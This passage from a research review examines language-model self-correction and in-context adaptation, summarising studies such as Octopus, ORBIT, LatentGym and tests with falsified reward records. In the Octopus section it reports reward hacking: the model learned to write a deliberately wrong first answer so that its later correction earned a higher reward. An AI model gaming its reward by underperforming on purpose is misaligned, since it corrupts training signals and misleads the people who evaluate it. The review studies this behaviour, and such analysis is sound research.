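Only the last two are reasoning models. Llama and Qwen recovered from over 40% of the errors in their own reasoning without being trained as reasoning models, so Silver and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that large models already have. QwQ's result suggests that this ability can depend on writing style. When the opening was written in another model's style, QwQ often failed to start its usual self-questioning, and its score fell by more than 40 points.

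Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, as Tsui's results also suggest. In a printed example, the problem sets overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate and the planted line uses 1.5, so the model only has to reread the question to catch the error. Models rarely make such errors on their own. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly even though the planted error has corrupted their written reasoning.

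### Visible errors and unprompted doubt

Kim and colleagues counted natural corrections. They had models answer each of 600 maths problems eight times and used GPT-5 to find the responses that went wrong, changed course and ended with the right answer. A correction is *reactive* if it followed a visible problem in the text, such as a failed check or a contradiction. It is *proactive* if the model questioned an earlier step when no such problem had appeared.

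| Model | Reactive | Proactive | Share of proactive doubts that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35 | 9 | not reported |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 23 | 2 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 15.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 | 37.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 | 23.9% |

The first two models had no training in long reasoning and corrected themselves in less than 1% of their responses. The reasoning models did so in 13% to 16%, and about a quarter of those corrections were proactive, meaning that no contradiction had prompted them. Proactive corrections matter because many mistakes never produce a contradiction, so a model that corrects itself only after finding one will continue to a wrong answer.

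On average, only about one in four proactive doubts concerned reasoning that was wrong. Kim and colleagues consider unreliable doubt better than none. That is true if the model usually confirms its correct steps when it rechecks them, because an unfounded doubt then only uses extra tokens. If the model often abandons correct steps, the inequality from the last section applies, and frequent doubt can lower accuracy.

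### Pairing wrong answers with right ones

Vision-language models also produce few successful corrections to train on. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, adding "Wait" to a reasoning model's answer corrected 0.3% of answers and changed 0.2% from right to wrong. The paper's method, Octopus, creates more examples by recombining responses. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with a first answer, a marker and a second answer. Octopus pairs every first answer with every second one, then selects a balanced set of 16 from the resulting 64 pairs, favoring those that go from wrong to right.

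Rewarding such responses directly had led to the behavior that SCoRe's separate scoring is meant to prevent. A wrong answer followed by a right one earned 1, while two right answers earned 0.75, and both answers shared the reward. After about 200 training steps, the model would reason correctly, write down a wrong first answer anyway, and then correct it. Octopus therefore begins by training only the second answer. Later it also trains the first, but only in pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong.

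Octopus averaged 71.7% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 67.4% without the added pairs and 68.6% with pairs combined at random, so choosing informative pairs helped more than the extra data did. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, reached 70.7% when it generated 16 responses per question, but took about 40% longer per training step.

The model may be learning to try again more than to find its mistakes. The second answer in a manufactured pair was written after a different first answer, so it can't point out the error in the one it now follows. The training rewards a complete new solution after the marker. This second solution can still be better than the first, and the paper reports that adding more markers at test time kept raising accuracy.

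### Did the change of mind help?

When longer reasoning improves accuracy, the model may not be correcting errors. It may be working in smaller steps or exploring more before it commits to an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located each point where eight reasoning models had reached a possible answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of what followed only confirmed the answer. This later reasoning took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

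They also fine-tuned two models on reasoning cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longest versions beat training on the shortest by about 4 points, and 3.75 of those came from better first answers. The extra rechecking in the examples had therefore made the models better at solving problems but hardly any better at correcting wrong answers. This measure doesn't capture doubts that arise before the first complete answer, where much of the useful backtracking may happen.

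Comparing responses with and without a change of course can also mislead in the other direction, by making the change look more harmful than it is. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million responses by models at different stages of GRPO training. About 6% contained a clear change of strategy. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 14% of the time in such responses and 33% of the time in the others. But models change strategy when a response is already going badly, so this gap doesn't show that changing strategy causes wrong answers. Among responses to the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8. Some of the remaining gap could have the same cause, since one response to a problem can go worse than another. The paper has stronger evidence that changes of strategy did not become more helpful as training went on.

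Experiments that cause a change of mind are more informative. Kim and colleagues took wrong responses by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway, and let the models continue with or without an added doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" With the doubt, around 15% recovered. Without it, hardly any recovered when the cut came 90% of the way through, so sampling a new ending doesn't explain the effect. However, every response was wrong to begin with, so doubt could only help. The early studies that stopped revising once the model was right had the same flaw.

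d'Aliberti and Ribeiro included right answers as well. They asked models to reconsider every response, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers repaired and 23,500 spoiled. On cryptic crosswords, repairs and losses nearly cancelled out. This test shows a real net benefit on maths, but it lacks the control that Kim and colleagues had. A second pass without any expression of doubt might have helped as much.

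Fine-tuning on solutions that express no doubt lowers accuracy, though again the cause is unclear. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 800 of its own correct solutions, which it had been instructed to write without expressing uncertainty. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The lack of doubt may be responsible, but problems that the model can solve without hesitating are also likely to be easier and have shorter solutions, so it may have learned to stop thinking too soon. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary solutions to the same problems would help separate these causes.

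Kim and colleagues explain the value of written doubt in terms of information, arguing that a model's uncertainty can't affect what it writes next until it appears in the text. But the text so far already determines the internal state of a network with fixed weights, so writing the doubt down strictly adds no information. It can still change what the model computes next, for example by starting a check. Models can also carry internal signs of an error that they never mention. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal states. Given one right and one wrong piece of reasoning, it ranked the right one higher 95% of the time, although the models expressed almost the same confidence in both. The researchers' attempts to use this signal to correct the reasoning failed.

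## Transfer to unseen tasks

A model that asks sharper questions or rechecks its algebra may have acquired a learned adaptive algorithm, a general rule in its fixed weights that turns experience of a new task instance into better actions on it. It may also have acquired fixed habits that happen to suit many tasks, such as opening with a question that halves the possibilities. Either could raise its score on a game it has never played. Four results together would point to an adaptive algorithm:

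- The model improves from one attempt to the next on an unfamiliar task.
- It loses that improvement when researchers remove the record of its earlier attempts, or replace it with a false one.
- It does better than a model trained on the same tasks one attempt at a time.
- It succeeds where the habits it learned in training are wrong.

As the two-arm game showed, even an ideal learner brings its training habits to a new setting. A test of transfer should check whether the learner drops a wrong habit once results show it is wrong, so later attempts matter more than the first.

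Improvement across attempts can also come from copying. A model that finds a secret code in its first attempt can win the next two by repeating it, which takes memory but no inference. Series in which every earlier attempt failed are therefore more informative.

Most of the transfer described so far is more limited than this. Paprika gave the model one attempt at each held-out game, LaMer's harder boards and new chores resembled those in training, and the bandit studies changed only the payouts, the arms or the length of the game.

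### ORBIT and two new games

Lin and colleagues designed ORBIT to test improvement on unfamiliar games. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, hangman, Wordle and a simplified blackjack, then tested it on two other games. In Maze, the model sees only the four squares next to it and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a three-digit code from 120 possibilities.

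The model makes three attempts at each instance with the full record in its context. Its reward is the number of attempts it wins, so a losing first attempt gets credit for later wins, as in LaMer. The prompt tells the model to use what it learned in earlier attempts. These are the success rates on the third attempt, over 256 instances of each game:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
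| None | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The ORBIT model's success also rose from attempt to attempt in both games, while the single-attempt model soon levelled off or got worse. ORBIT's lead on Mastermind is far too large to be chance, but its 10-point lead on Maze is less certain, especially since the paper reports no repeated training runs.

The single-attempt model had never trained with a finished attempt in its context, so by the third attempt its context contained an unfamiliar kind of text. A fairer baseline would train on the same three-attempt series but credit each attempt only with its own reward. MR-Search made that comparison for web search and found that also crediting each attempt for later attempts' rewards added about 2 points. Some of ORBIT's lead may likewise come from training with earlier attempts in context.

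Mastermind is also more familiar to the model than it looks, because it resembles Wordle. ORBIT's model played each Wordle word three times in training, so it could learn to repeat a winning word, or to continue eliminating candidates from where the last attempt stopped. Both strategies work unchanged in Mastermind. Skill at Wordle alone can't explain the result, because the single-attempt model practised Wordle too.

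Much of ORBIT's success on the third attempt could come from repeating codes that had already won. Suppose a model has a 26% chance of finding the code in each attempt, learns nothing from its failures, and always repeats a code that won. Its success rate on the third attempt would be 1 − 0.74³, or about 0.59, the same as ORBIT's. The success rate on third attempts that follow two failures would show whether ORBIT also learns from failures, but Lin and colleagues don't report it. A careful player could work out any of the 120 codes within the six guesses of the first two attempts and would always win the third, so the model leaves much of the available information unused.

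For Maze, they did measure what happens after failure, by counting the squares a model reached that it hadn't visited before:

| Training | New squares after one failure | New squares after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single attempts | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

After one failure, single-attempt training accounts for about four-fifths of the increase over the untrained model, and training over several attempts adds little more than half a square. The counts also come from different mazes because each model fails on its own set. Better use of information may therefore explain more of ORBIT's advantage than better exploration. In one printed series of attempts, the model recalled after two failures that going up from a certain square had led nowhere, went right instead and reached the goal. This example shows adaptation from failure, but not how often it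 happens.

Lin and colleagues also trained versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better mainly on the third attempt. On the first attempt they hardly improved, and the largest sometimes did worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models use the first attempt more for gathering information. However, they picked each model's checkpoint by its third-attempt success, apparently on the test games themselves, which favours this pattern.

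The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, on the average of the two games, although GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model in general. But the small model had trained on series of exactly this form, and outsiders don't know whether GPT-5.2 had.

### When the record is false

The ORBIT experiments did not include removing or falsifying the record. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tried both on models without special training for adaptation. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B attempted the same Python problem or simulated science task many times, with its earlier attempts and their scores in context. The researchers kept the attempts but flipped the scores, so that the best attempt had the worst score, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out. The random scores serve as a test because, as *PARL* (2025) explains,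 a model that does equally well with them isn't learning from the reward.

The model improved almost as much with false scores as with true ones, but the improvement depended on having attempts at the same problem in the context. On one set of Python problems, its average score was about 0.25 with its own earlier attempts at the problem and 0.12 with attempts at a different problem.

Much of the model's use of the record was copying. The model wrote the lowest-scoring program in 0.7% of its responses without any record, and in 2.5% when the context included that program and its low score. Moving the best program to the end of the record raised that program's share of responses from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger effect than any change to the scores had.

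Another of their results is weaker evidence than it sounds. Across six models, the record helped in 147 model-problem combinations, and true scores beat both false versions in only 14 of them. If the scores made no difference and there were no ties, the true version would still come first about a third of the time, or in 49 combinations. So ties must have been common, and a problem that a model solves equally well under every condition can't show whether the model uses the scores.

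False scores also remove only part of the evidence in programming, because a model can sometimes detect that a program is wrong without the score. In Mastermind, the replies are the only evidence about the secret code, so falsifying them would be a much stricter test. No such test seems to have been published for a language model trained to adapt. The closest result is that small networks trained on bandits fell to chance without the reward in their input.

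### Sequences with a hidden pattern

*LatentGym*, by Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, tests whether a model can learn a pattern shared by a sequence of games. The researchers choose the pattern, so they know what there is to learn. In number guessing, the model plays ten games, each with a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and is told after each guess whether the secret is higher or lower. In one sequence, every secret is 592, 781 or 926. Halving the range each time takes about nine guesses, but a player who has noticed the pattern can start with 781 and needs at most two.

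They first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is a leading model today. All three secrets had appeared by the third game of the sequence above, yet GPT-4o and Claude kept opening with 500. In one run printed in the paper, a hint that there might be a pattern didn't change GPT-4o's play. In another sequence, Gemini noted that the secrets so far had ranged from 1,461 to 2,278, then opened with 5,365. Even telling the models the pattern sometimes lowered their scores. In word ladder, where the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, models that knew about a useful intermediate word proposed words the game didn't accept.

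Each condition had only five runs, and in number guessing, missing the pattern lowered the score only slightly. Each guess deducts 0.02 points, so knowing the three secrets would add about 0.15 points per game. GPT-4o's printed run scored 8.42 out of a possible 9.8 points without any sign of learning the pattern.

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, either on single games or on sequences of ten games, rewarding the total across the sequence. Sequence training used ten times as many games per training step, so some of its advantage may come from extra practice. After training on four kinds of game, the sequence-trained model scored 7.92 at number guessing, compared with 6.73 for the single-game model and 2.97 for the untrained model. A program that halved the range and ignored the pattern would have scored about 8.2, so most of the gain came from learning to play the game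 rather than from using the pattern. The sequence-trained model did make some use of the pattern, earning 0.86 in the tenth game, slightly more than the program's average of 0.82.

To test transfer to new patterns, they trained separate models on three patterns in each of six games and held out a fourth. Sequence training beat single-game training in five games, with an average lead of 26% across all six. In Wordle, for example, sequence training scored 5.07 and single-game training scored 3.07.

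The exception is the secretary game, which comes closest to testing habits that are wrong for the new task. Twenty numbers appear one at a time, and the player must accept one without seeing those that follow. Accepting the largest earns 1, and anything else earns at most 0.5. At least two of the three training patterns put the largest number first or second, but in the test it always came last. A player who waited until the end once could notice the pattern and win every later game.

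The sequence-trained model scored 4.31 out of 10, no better than the untrained model's 4.33, and earned only 0.38 in the tenth game. Accepting a number ends the game, so a player who accepts early never sees the later numbers that would show the mistake, much as a greedy player in a bandit task never returns to the best arm. The paper gives two versions of the training patterns. One includes sequences that rise steadily to the largest number, so if that version is right, the model had already practised waiting.

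### Transfer to new games

A harder test leaves out a whole game. The table shows total reward over ten games for models trained on the other three games or on all four:

| Game tested | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

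Training on other games helped each time, but only 2% to 25% as much as training that included the game itself. The trained model also showed little sign of learning within a sequence. From the first game to the tenth, reward fell by 9% in number guessing and rose by 4% to 5% in word ladder and hangman. It rose by 32% in the secretary game, where the untrained model also gained 24%. Mittal and colleagues didn't test single-game training in this way, so the small gains could come from better general play.

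### Handing over the record

A model can do well late in a sequence because it gathered useful information or because it used the information well. To separate the two, Mittal and colleagues have one model play the first few games, then give the full record to another model, which plays the rest. They score only the games played by the second model.

Suppose model S has trained on single games and model Q on sequences, and they switch after the fourth game. These figures are invented:

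| Plays games 1 to 4 | Plays games 5 to 10 | Reward in games 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| S | S | 3.0 |
| Q | S | 3.3 |
| S | Q | 3.9 |
| Q | Q | 4.2 |

S earns a reward of 3.3 when it finishes from Q's record, 10% more than the 3.0 it earns from its own. When both start from S's record, Q earns 3.9, 30% more than S. When Q finishes, it earns 8% more from its own record than from S's, and when both start from Q's record, Q earns 27% more than S. In this example, Q is somewhat better at gathering information and much better in the games that follow.

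The real results for number guessing looked similar. With a switch after four games, using the sequence-trained model's record improved results by 2.5% to 14%, and having that model finish improved them by 16% to 30%. In hangman, the record had a larger effect (30% to 45%) than the finishing (12% to 25%). In word ladder, both effects were small.

However, a model can also score higher in the last six games because it is better at the game. Suppose that with an empty record, S would earn 3.0 in those games and Q would earn 3.7. Then 0.7 of Q's 0.9-point lead would not come from using the record. The experiment needs this empty-record control to measure how well a model uses experience.

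A record of well-played games might also help by giving the model examples to copy, even if it doesn't reveal the pattern. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) suggests that a model given another model's history picks up that model's habits of reasoning and tool use, and Kwon's results show that models readily copy what is in their context. The hand-over tests also used games from training, so they don't show how well either skill transfers.

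### Less feedback in training

After each game in a sequence, the model learned either only how it had done or the correct answer as well. Mittal and colleagues trained models under both conditions and tested each model under both:

| Feedback in training | Tested with answers shown | Tested without answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 8.94 | 8.43 |
| Answers not shown | 9.04 | 8.90 |

Models trained without the answers did at least as well as models trained with them when the answers were available at test time, and clearly better when they weren't. Each figure averages six training runs, so this result is better supported than most of those above. The researchers call it counterintuitive, but it fits the theory of learned exploration, because there is less reason to find the answer during a game if it always appears afterwards. The tests changed the feedback but used familiar games,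 so they don't show whether sparse feedback also helps with new games.

### Adapting in context, in weights or both

A model can also improve with experience even if it wasn't trained to explore. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave an off-the-shelf Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four settings. It fixed bugs in one code library, handled files through simulated apps, took measurements in a simulated laboratory and repaired queries to one database.

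The model first made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then adapted before moving on, by keeping some attempts in its context, by updating its weights with GRPO, or both. The table shows success rates averaged over five task orders, using the best rule for choosing what to keep in context:

| Adaptation | Code library | File tasks | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
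|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone raised mean success by more than 20 points, over twice the gain from updating weights. Doing both added another 2.2 points, which could be chance. But adding GRPO raised the mean under all four rules for keeping attempts. Under one rule, it added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of setting and task order.

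Improvement with experience therefore does not by itself show that exploration training worked. The comparison has to include an untrained model given the same record, as it did in ORBIT. The new tasks here could also be very similar to old ones. The 21 file tasks were three variants each of seven templates, so the context often held a solution that needed only small changes.

The record saved the model work, but it also encouraged shortcuts. The model sensibly stopped looking up instructions it had already seen, but in the database tasks it also more often submitted answers without running a query first. In one file task, it had to split a $119 bill among four people. It asked each of three roommates for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and submitted without checking. A version that also updated its weights asked for the right amount and checked the requests before submitting. GRPO brought back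 the checks in all four settings, which suggests that reward can correct habits a model picks up from its own context. The researchers didn't force or forbid the checks, so their effect on success is unknown.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested finished agents without their records. In the code library, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with its record and updated weights, 32.1% without the record, and 23.6% with the record but its original weights. Part of its ability therefore depended on the record, but it had already attempted these tasks, so the record could contain their solutions. Records from other settings raised success in the code library but lowered it on the file tasks, so the model didn't reliably ignore unhelpful experience.

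### Tests still to run

Other work confirms that training can teach habits that fail elsewhere. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement fine-tuning in one environment usually helped in others. But after training in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Webshop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), trained agents could handle harder versions of a game but not different games. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found that curiosity about an environment didn't carry over between domains either, though its models had only supervised training.

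Measured against the four results listed at the start, the main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Improves on unfamiliar tasks | Needs a true record | Beats single-attempt training | Drops wrong habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | In both games | Not tested | In both games | Not tested |
| LatentGym, new patterns | In five of six games | Not tested | In five of six games | No sign in the secretary game |
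| LatentGym, new games | Weakly | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Context or weights | Yes, without exploration training | Partly, on tasks already attempted | Not tested | Not tested directly |

In the most useful missing test, researchers could take ORBIT's model after two failed attempts at Mastermind and replace the replies in its context with replies for a different code. This would need no further training. If the model reasons from the record, it should then guess codes that fit the false replies, but if it follows fixed habits, it should play as before. Only series without a win should be used, so that the model can't simply copy a winning code from its context.

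Testing the value of reward from later attempts would require new training runs. Two models would play the same number of three-attempt series with the same records in context, but for one model, each attempt would earn only its own reward. A hand-over test, in which one model continues from the other's record, could then show whether any advantage came from gathering information or using it. The test would use games that neither model had trained on, with an empty record as a control.

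Researchers could test whether a model can overcome wrong habits by reversing a familiar signal. After training on ordinary Wordle, the model could play a version in which green marks a letter that isn't in the word and grey marks one in the right place, without being told of the change. Any player should do badly on the first attempt. A model that had learned to adapt would work out the new meanings from the feedback and recover over the next few attempts, while one that had learned only Wordle would keep building its guesses around the wrong letters.
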